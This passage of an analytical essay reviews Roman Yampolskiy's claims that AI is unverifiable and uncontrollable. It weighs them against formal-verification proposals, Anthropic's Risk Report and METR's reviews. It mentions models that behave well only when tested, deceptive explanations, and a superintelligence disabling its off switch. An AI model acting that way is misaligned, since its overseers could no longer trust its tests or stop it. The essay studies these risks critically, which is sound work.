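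The larger problem is that "with safety in mind" is ambiguous. The frontier companies all employ people to make their models safer, so in this sense the chance is far above 9%. But Russell's reply requires an AI built so that people can check it, and no leading company has a model like that. Their models are neural networks whose behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what a model will do. If one of these companies builds the first AGI by its present methods, the chance that Yampolskiy should have estimated is close to zero, which supports his pessimism about practice even though his arithmetic is weak.

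Even then, Rice's theorem would not settle whether anyone could verify that AI. "Arbitrary" in the theorem means that the method has to work for every program. Yampolskiy uses the word for a program made without thinking about safety, and such a program may well be easy to check.

### Provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose running a powerful AI's code only if it comes with a proof that it meets people's requirements. Finding the proof might take superhuman intelligence, but a simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust or even understand the AI that found it. For neural networks, they suggest using AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They also want hardware that will not run code without a proof. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to outwit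 its guards, but Tegmark and Omohundro answer that no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is mathematically impossible.

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, described a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification if the model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the regress is not an objection to it. In 2016, Yampolskiy had quoted warnings from another co-author, Sanjit Seshia, about the difficulty of verifying AI.

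A third proposal, from Gabriel Melo and colleagues in *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), starts from Rice's theorem. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. They suggest building AIs from operations already proved to be aligned and requiring every AI to stop after a finite number of steps. This would avoid the halting problem, but today's language models hardly suffer from it, because they compute each word in a fixed number of operations and their operators can cap the length of the answer. In principle, someone could verify such a model by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 prompts of a thousand fragments each, which is too many to try.

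The main objection to all three proposals is that a proof is about a mathematical description, which may not match the real world. Andrew Dickson argued this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Yampolskiy had earlier quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said that a proof of safety might stop applying when physicists revise their theories. A more ordinary example is that in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next, so a program with a flawless proof can still go wrong if its proof depends on memory keeping what the program stored there. This is a serious objection to a guarantee about the whole world, but less so to a guarantee about a program, because engineers can list such assumptions and test them.

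Proofs about programs have recently become much easier to produce. Yampolskiy noted in 2016 that developers released most software without any attempt at formal verification, and the proof for seL4, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, had taken 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. OpenNET's *Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see if it crashes. The project turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The proofs run to about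 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them. Yudkowsky's security expert worried about this kind of program, in which the bad inputs are too rare for random tests to find. A separate proof checker goes through every line, so nobody has to trust Claude. This case is an exception to Yampolskiy's trade-off, because a more capable AI has made other software easier to verify.

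The comparison with seL4 slightly overstates what the new project has proved. Klein's team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a test program built from a library won't crash with a memory error. More importantly for AI, "does not crash" is much easier to define than "safe". An image decoder that has been proved not to crash can still display a forged photograph.

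Researchers have proved some things about small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks of 300 artificial neurons that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that certain networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of speed and distance. They could do this because the networks were tiny and the inputs were a few measurements with exact meanings. A language model receives text, and nobody has yet written a definition of harm in terms of text that a proof could use, so even a perfect verifier could not prove that the model is harmless.

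### The assurance that companies have

Without proofs, AI companies rely on arguments about probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means goals or tendencies that the company did not intend its models to have. Four weaker claims support this one. Experience with earlier models and the company's tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

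Combining the four kinds of evidence works best if they don't all fail for the same reason. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then, the tests are misleading, and the good record of earlier models may be too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case. In one section of the report, Claude reviews the assessment, which is close to the self-verifier that Yampolskiy warned about. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

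METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their check was fairly light, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say it removed nothing and they changed none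 of their conclusions.

The regress of verifiers hardly matters here, because it concerns the small doubt left after many good checks, and in this case the first outside check found large gaps. Yampolskiy's point about capability matters more, because an assurance that rests on what models can't do gets weaker as they improve. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

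## Uncontrollability, the 2024 book and its reception

Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people could not reliably stop or correct a superintelligence. If they could, they might accept one without a proof of safety. The article is the journal version of his 2020 paper on the subject, and his 2024 book develops the same argument.

After collecting dozens of definitions of the AI control problem, Yampolskiy defines it as the question of how humanity can remain "safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence. A solution must provide both safety and control, so a superintelligence that looked after people well but ignored their orders would not count, and neither would one that obeyed a tyrant.

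Yampolskiy adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of control methods into two kinds. Capability control limits what an AI can do, for example with isolated hardware or an off switch. Motivational control means designing an AI that does not want to cause harm. Yampolskiy regards capability control as temporary at best, so much of his argument is about how an AI should treat the wishes of the people it serves.

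### Four types of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop |
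| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

He also considers merging people with AI, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck, so the AI would end up making the decisions. He then sets out to prove that none of the four types can provide both safety and control "with 100% certainty".

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox similar to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order either. He says the AI is uncontrolled in both cases.

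The paradox shows only that no system can carry out every order that someone can put into words. A car that rejects the order "Disobey!" and drives on has harmed nobody, and it will still stop when its passenger tells it to. Yampolskiy distinguishes this order from those that are merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", but a safe system can reject both. The paradox also doesn't depend on intelligence, since it applies equally to a toy robot that takes spoken commands.

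His better argument against explicit control is that people give bad orders. A car that obeys literally may stop in fast traffic, and a superintelligence may serve a murderer. He argues that either the AI can resist malicious humans, in which case everyone else loses control of it too, or it can't, in which case it is unsafe. But an AI could refuse a few kinds of order from everybody and follow the rest, just as a truck with a speed limiter still goes where its driver wants. Whoever decides which orders the AI refuses would have a great deal of power, but other people would still keep much of their control.

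With delegated control, the AI decides everything, so humans lack control by definition. Yampolskiy argues that this is also unsafe, using the example of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". An AI that served the humanity resulting from this improvement would either force unfamiliar values on present humanity or change people until they accepted them, and then, he says, "they would not be us". The improved humanity might even adopt antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and die out. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's scenario in which a benevolent superintelligence concludes that it would be best for everyone not to exist, because nobody suffers from not existing.

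These are good reasons not to let an AI act on a forecast of humanity's distant values. People in 1500 would have had cause to fear a machine that imposed today's values on them overnight. But Yampolskiy goes further and says a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor and a patient can both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows more medicine.

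Later in the article, he compares humanity to babies, who are usually safe with their much more capable parents although they are not in charge. Babies therefore have safety without control, which he had said delegated control could not offer. He is right that people in this position would lose freedom, and many would hate to live like that, but losing freedom is not the same as extinction.

He spends much less time on implicit and aligned control, which he calls compromises between the two extremes, each trading safety against control "without guaranteeing either". That rules them out only if a guarantee is required. His own example also suggests that there isn't always a trade-off. The car that pulls onto the shoulder has more freedom to decide than the one that halts in its lane, yet it is safer and still does what the passenger asked. This contradicts his claim that greater autonomy is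 "synonymous with decreased safety".

Yampolskiy concedes that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system might be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". But he also writes that, on existential risk, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He may mean that the limited-risk system would not be superintelligent. If so, his case depends on the claim that control shrinks as capability grows. He illustrates this relationship with a graph but does not measure it.

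Yampolskiy's general reason for this claim is that a controller must be at least as intelligent as what it controls, so controlling one superintelligence would require another, which would need its own controller, and so on. But a small proof checker can reject a faulty proof from a far more capable AI. His claim is more plausible for tasks where nobody can define a bad result exactly, such as giving political advice.

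Yampolskiy considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to the hardest case would also cover the easier ones. But even if nobody can control that kind of superintelligence, people may be able to control others. He leaves the easier cases for future work.

### Impossibility results from other fields

The longest part of the article surveys impossibility results from more than a dozen fields, including economics, physics and astronomy. Yampolskiy argues that anyone who solved the control problem would first have to solve several problems that others have proved unsolvable. His list includes Rice's theorem and the regress of verifiers.

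Yampolskiy draws on cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory. If a hundred disturbances each need a different response and a regulator has only ten responses, it will fail on at least ninety of them. Roger Conant and Ashby later proved that the simplest regulator that does its job as well as possible has to be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence, because they can't model one. But a single response sometimes deals with many disturbances. For example, cutting the power stops a factory robot whatever has gone wrong with it. Yampolskiy warns that a superintelligence might disable its off switch, since it could not achieve its goals while switched off. That worry is serious, but it is based on the AI's goals rather than on Ashby's law.

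Other results concern disagreements about values. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. Any method that met this condition would therefore rank survival above extinction if everyone preferred survival. Yampolskiy notes that a few people would welcome human extinction, but Arrow's theorem does not rule out an AI that spares everyone else.

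On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy suggested getting around such disagreements by giving each person a virtual universe, so that an AI would have to satisfy only one person at a time. Developers would still have to make sure that the AI running these universes was safe.

A result about fairness shows how exact some of these theorems are. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag people who will default on a loan, and that half the applicants in one group and a fifth in another would default. In both groups, the program misses 10% of the defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A flag is then correct 90% of the time in the first group but only 69% in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that no program can equalize both error rates and the reliability of its flags across groups unless it never errs or the groups default equally often.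 The theorem limits how fair the program can be, but it does not mean the bank has lost control of it.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can work out what people want from their behavior alone. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. The two researchers say that telling which requires assumptions about people that behavior can't supply, such as that they rarely lose on purpose.

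Near the end, Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who thinks people should respond to an impossibility proof by looking for methods it does not cover. Lipton complains that people who write such proofs are often careless about which methods the proofs cover. Most theorems in the survey rule out a perfect or fully general method, and Yampolskiy would need to show that controlling an AI requires one. He seems to know that this work remains. In a notice that accompanied the summary by von Wendt and Ellen, he invited researchers to pick a theorem and analyze why it is relevant to AI, because he did not have time to do this for most of them.

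### The 2024 book

Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) presents the argument about control alongside chapters on verification, accidents, consciousness and skepticism about AI risk. "Unexplainable" and "unpredictable" are also technical terms in his work.

Yampolskiy uses "unpredictability" to mean that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its goals. In his proof, a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could also make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

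This still allows predictions about results. In an April 2026 interview on the show Triggernometry, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Yampolskiy said that he can't predict the moves of a better chess player but can predict that he will lose. The proof does not address whether developers can give a superintelligence goals that suit humans, but if they did, they could expect good results in the same way.

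Unexplainability means that, for some of an AI's decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation. Incomplete explanations can still be useful, but they may leave out what people need to know, especially if a deceptive AI wrote them.

### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy says that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle, and that the burden of proof is on those who think it is. He told Triggernometry that there is no paper or patent on how to control a superintelligence, "not even a good blog post". He was exaggerating, since Dalrymple and colleagues had published a detailed proposal in 2024. But nobody has shown that it or any other method would work on a superintelligence.

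Yampolskiy's burden of proof is one-sided as a rule about what to believe. The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible, and his own claim, that no safe design for a superintelligence exists, covers every design anyone could think of. In the 2022 article he quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a single counterexample would refute such a claim. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about how hard it is.

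The optimists Yampolskiy quotes do not have proofs either. Tobias Baumann, for example, gave a 90% chance that AI systems would share their operators' goals, then lowered it to 80% out of respect for people who disagreed. His main reasons are that developers can design an AI as they like and need only one approach that works. Yampolskiy is right that this is an opinion, but he also relies on judgment when he applies the theorems to AI.

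His rule makes more sense as a condition for building superintelligence. The burden of proof is on a drug company to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it. A company that wants to build something that could kill everyone should have to meet at least as high a standard. But drug regulators accept evidence from trials, which never provides certainty. If Yampolskiy demands certainty, his own unverifiability thesis implies that no company can ever provide it, so his condition amounts to a permanent ban.

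### How others received the argument

Much of the detailed criticism appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long been interested in AI risk, where von Wendt and Ellen posted their summary in 2022. The top comment got more votes than the summary. The commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems, but said that the arguments were mostly about "grossly non-central semantics" and proved nothing about impossibility. The commenter also objected that Yampolskiy had discussed two extreme types of control and dismissed everything in between.

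This criticism applies to the "Disobey!" paradox and to Yampolskiy's statement that a controlled superintelligence cannot exist "by definition", but it does not cover the survey. Linda Linsefors, a co-founder of the research program AI Safety Camp, thought that the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the article and undersold the survey, and she expected the summary to make people less interested in his work. The survey is more substantial than the paradox, but its theorems can't be used to answer the commenter until someone connects them to AI in detail.

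Ellen took the idea further in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, which draws on the work of Forrest Landry. Landry argues that machines need different physical conditions from living things, so in the long run they would make the Earth unsuitable for life, whatever goals their designers gave them. One commenter valued this ecological thinking but felt that the claim to have shown the problem unsolvable detracted from it. The commenter did not think the outcome was logically necessary, since machines could also use the rest of the solar system. On the EA Forum, another reader agreed that containing an increasingly intelligent AI would probably be fraught, but disagreed with Ellen's claim as it applied to alignment.

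Academics have paid the work some attention. In the 2022 article, Yampolskiy thanks the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson for comments on a draft, though Aaronson may not have agreed with it. According to the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yampolskiy presented the book at a philosophy seminar on May 16, 2025, and Vadim Vasiliev and Dmitry Volkov were among those who discussed it. The book has reached a much larger audience through interviews, which tend to turn to how likely he thinks extinction is.

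### The 99.9% estimate

In 2024, Yampolskiy put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%. Introducing him on the podcast that year, Fridman gave a higher figure, "99.99 and many more nines", and said that engineers who build AI usually estimate between 1% and 20%. Yampolskiy appears not to have changed his mind. The 99.9% figure is in the headlines of VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview from June 2026, and International Business Times UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns*, published in October 2026.

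If the risk is constant, a 99.9% chance of extinction over a century is about 6.7% a year, or roughly 50% a decade. This number is hard to derive from his arguments. For AI to cause extinction in the way he describes, someone has to build a superintelligence within the century, people have to fail to control it, and it has to kill everyone. The combined probability can reach 99.9% only if each step is at least that likely, given the steps before it.

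His argument about control supports the second step. On the third, he writes in the 2022 article that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", and he told Fridman that people might survive like animals in a zoo. Fridman suggested that there are a limited number of ways to kill everyone, so people could prepare for the effects, such as a new virus or a power failure, without knowing how an AI would cause them. Yampolskiy replied that squirrels could never imagine how humans might kill them. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but not to be 99.9% sure that one of them will kill everyone.

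The first step, building superintelligence, is also uncertain, since Yampolskiy urges people not to take it and thinks governments could agree not to. He may mean that extinction is 99.9% likely if someone builds superintelligence. Headlines leave out this condition, but he told Fridman, "If we create general superintelligences, I don't see a good outcome".

### His changing view of a ban

In 2016, Yampolskiy thought a ban on AGI could not work. By 2022 he wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and suggested combining many narrow AIs instead of building one general system. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his 2024 book, reports his view that nobody should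 develop AI without proof that people can control it.

Yampolskiy favors narrow AI systems. He told Triggernometry that they could cure cancer "one specific disease at a time", and pointed out that one had already made great progress on predicting how proteins fold. Some accounts make his opposition to AI sound broader than it is. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* reported that he wanted the world to stop developing AI.

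The interviewers objected that China would not stop. Yampolskiy said he suspected it would if the United States signaled that it was not entering an arms race, because China's leaders are scientists and engineers. He also argued that the race makes no sense, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would be equally deadly whoever built it. This argument should persuade anyone who already believes control is impossible, but a government that thinks it has a fair chance of controlling a superintelligence, and its rival a poor one, still has a reason to want to be first.

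A ban is also a security system, because it has to stop determined people from building what it prohibits, possibly for centuries. Yampolskiy holds that every security system eventually fails, so by his reasoning a ban would too. He could fairly answer that a ban that holds for fifty years gives humanity another fifty years, but a developer could defend an imperfect safety mechanism in the same way.
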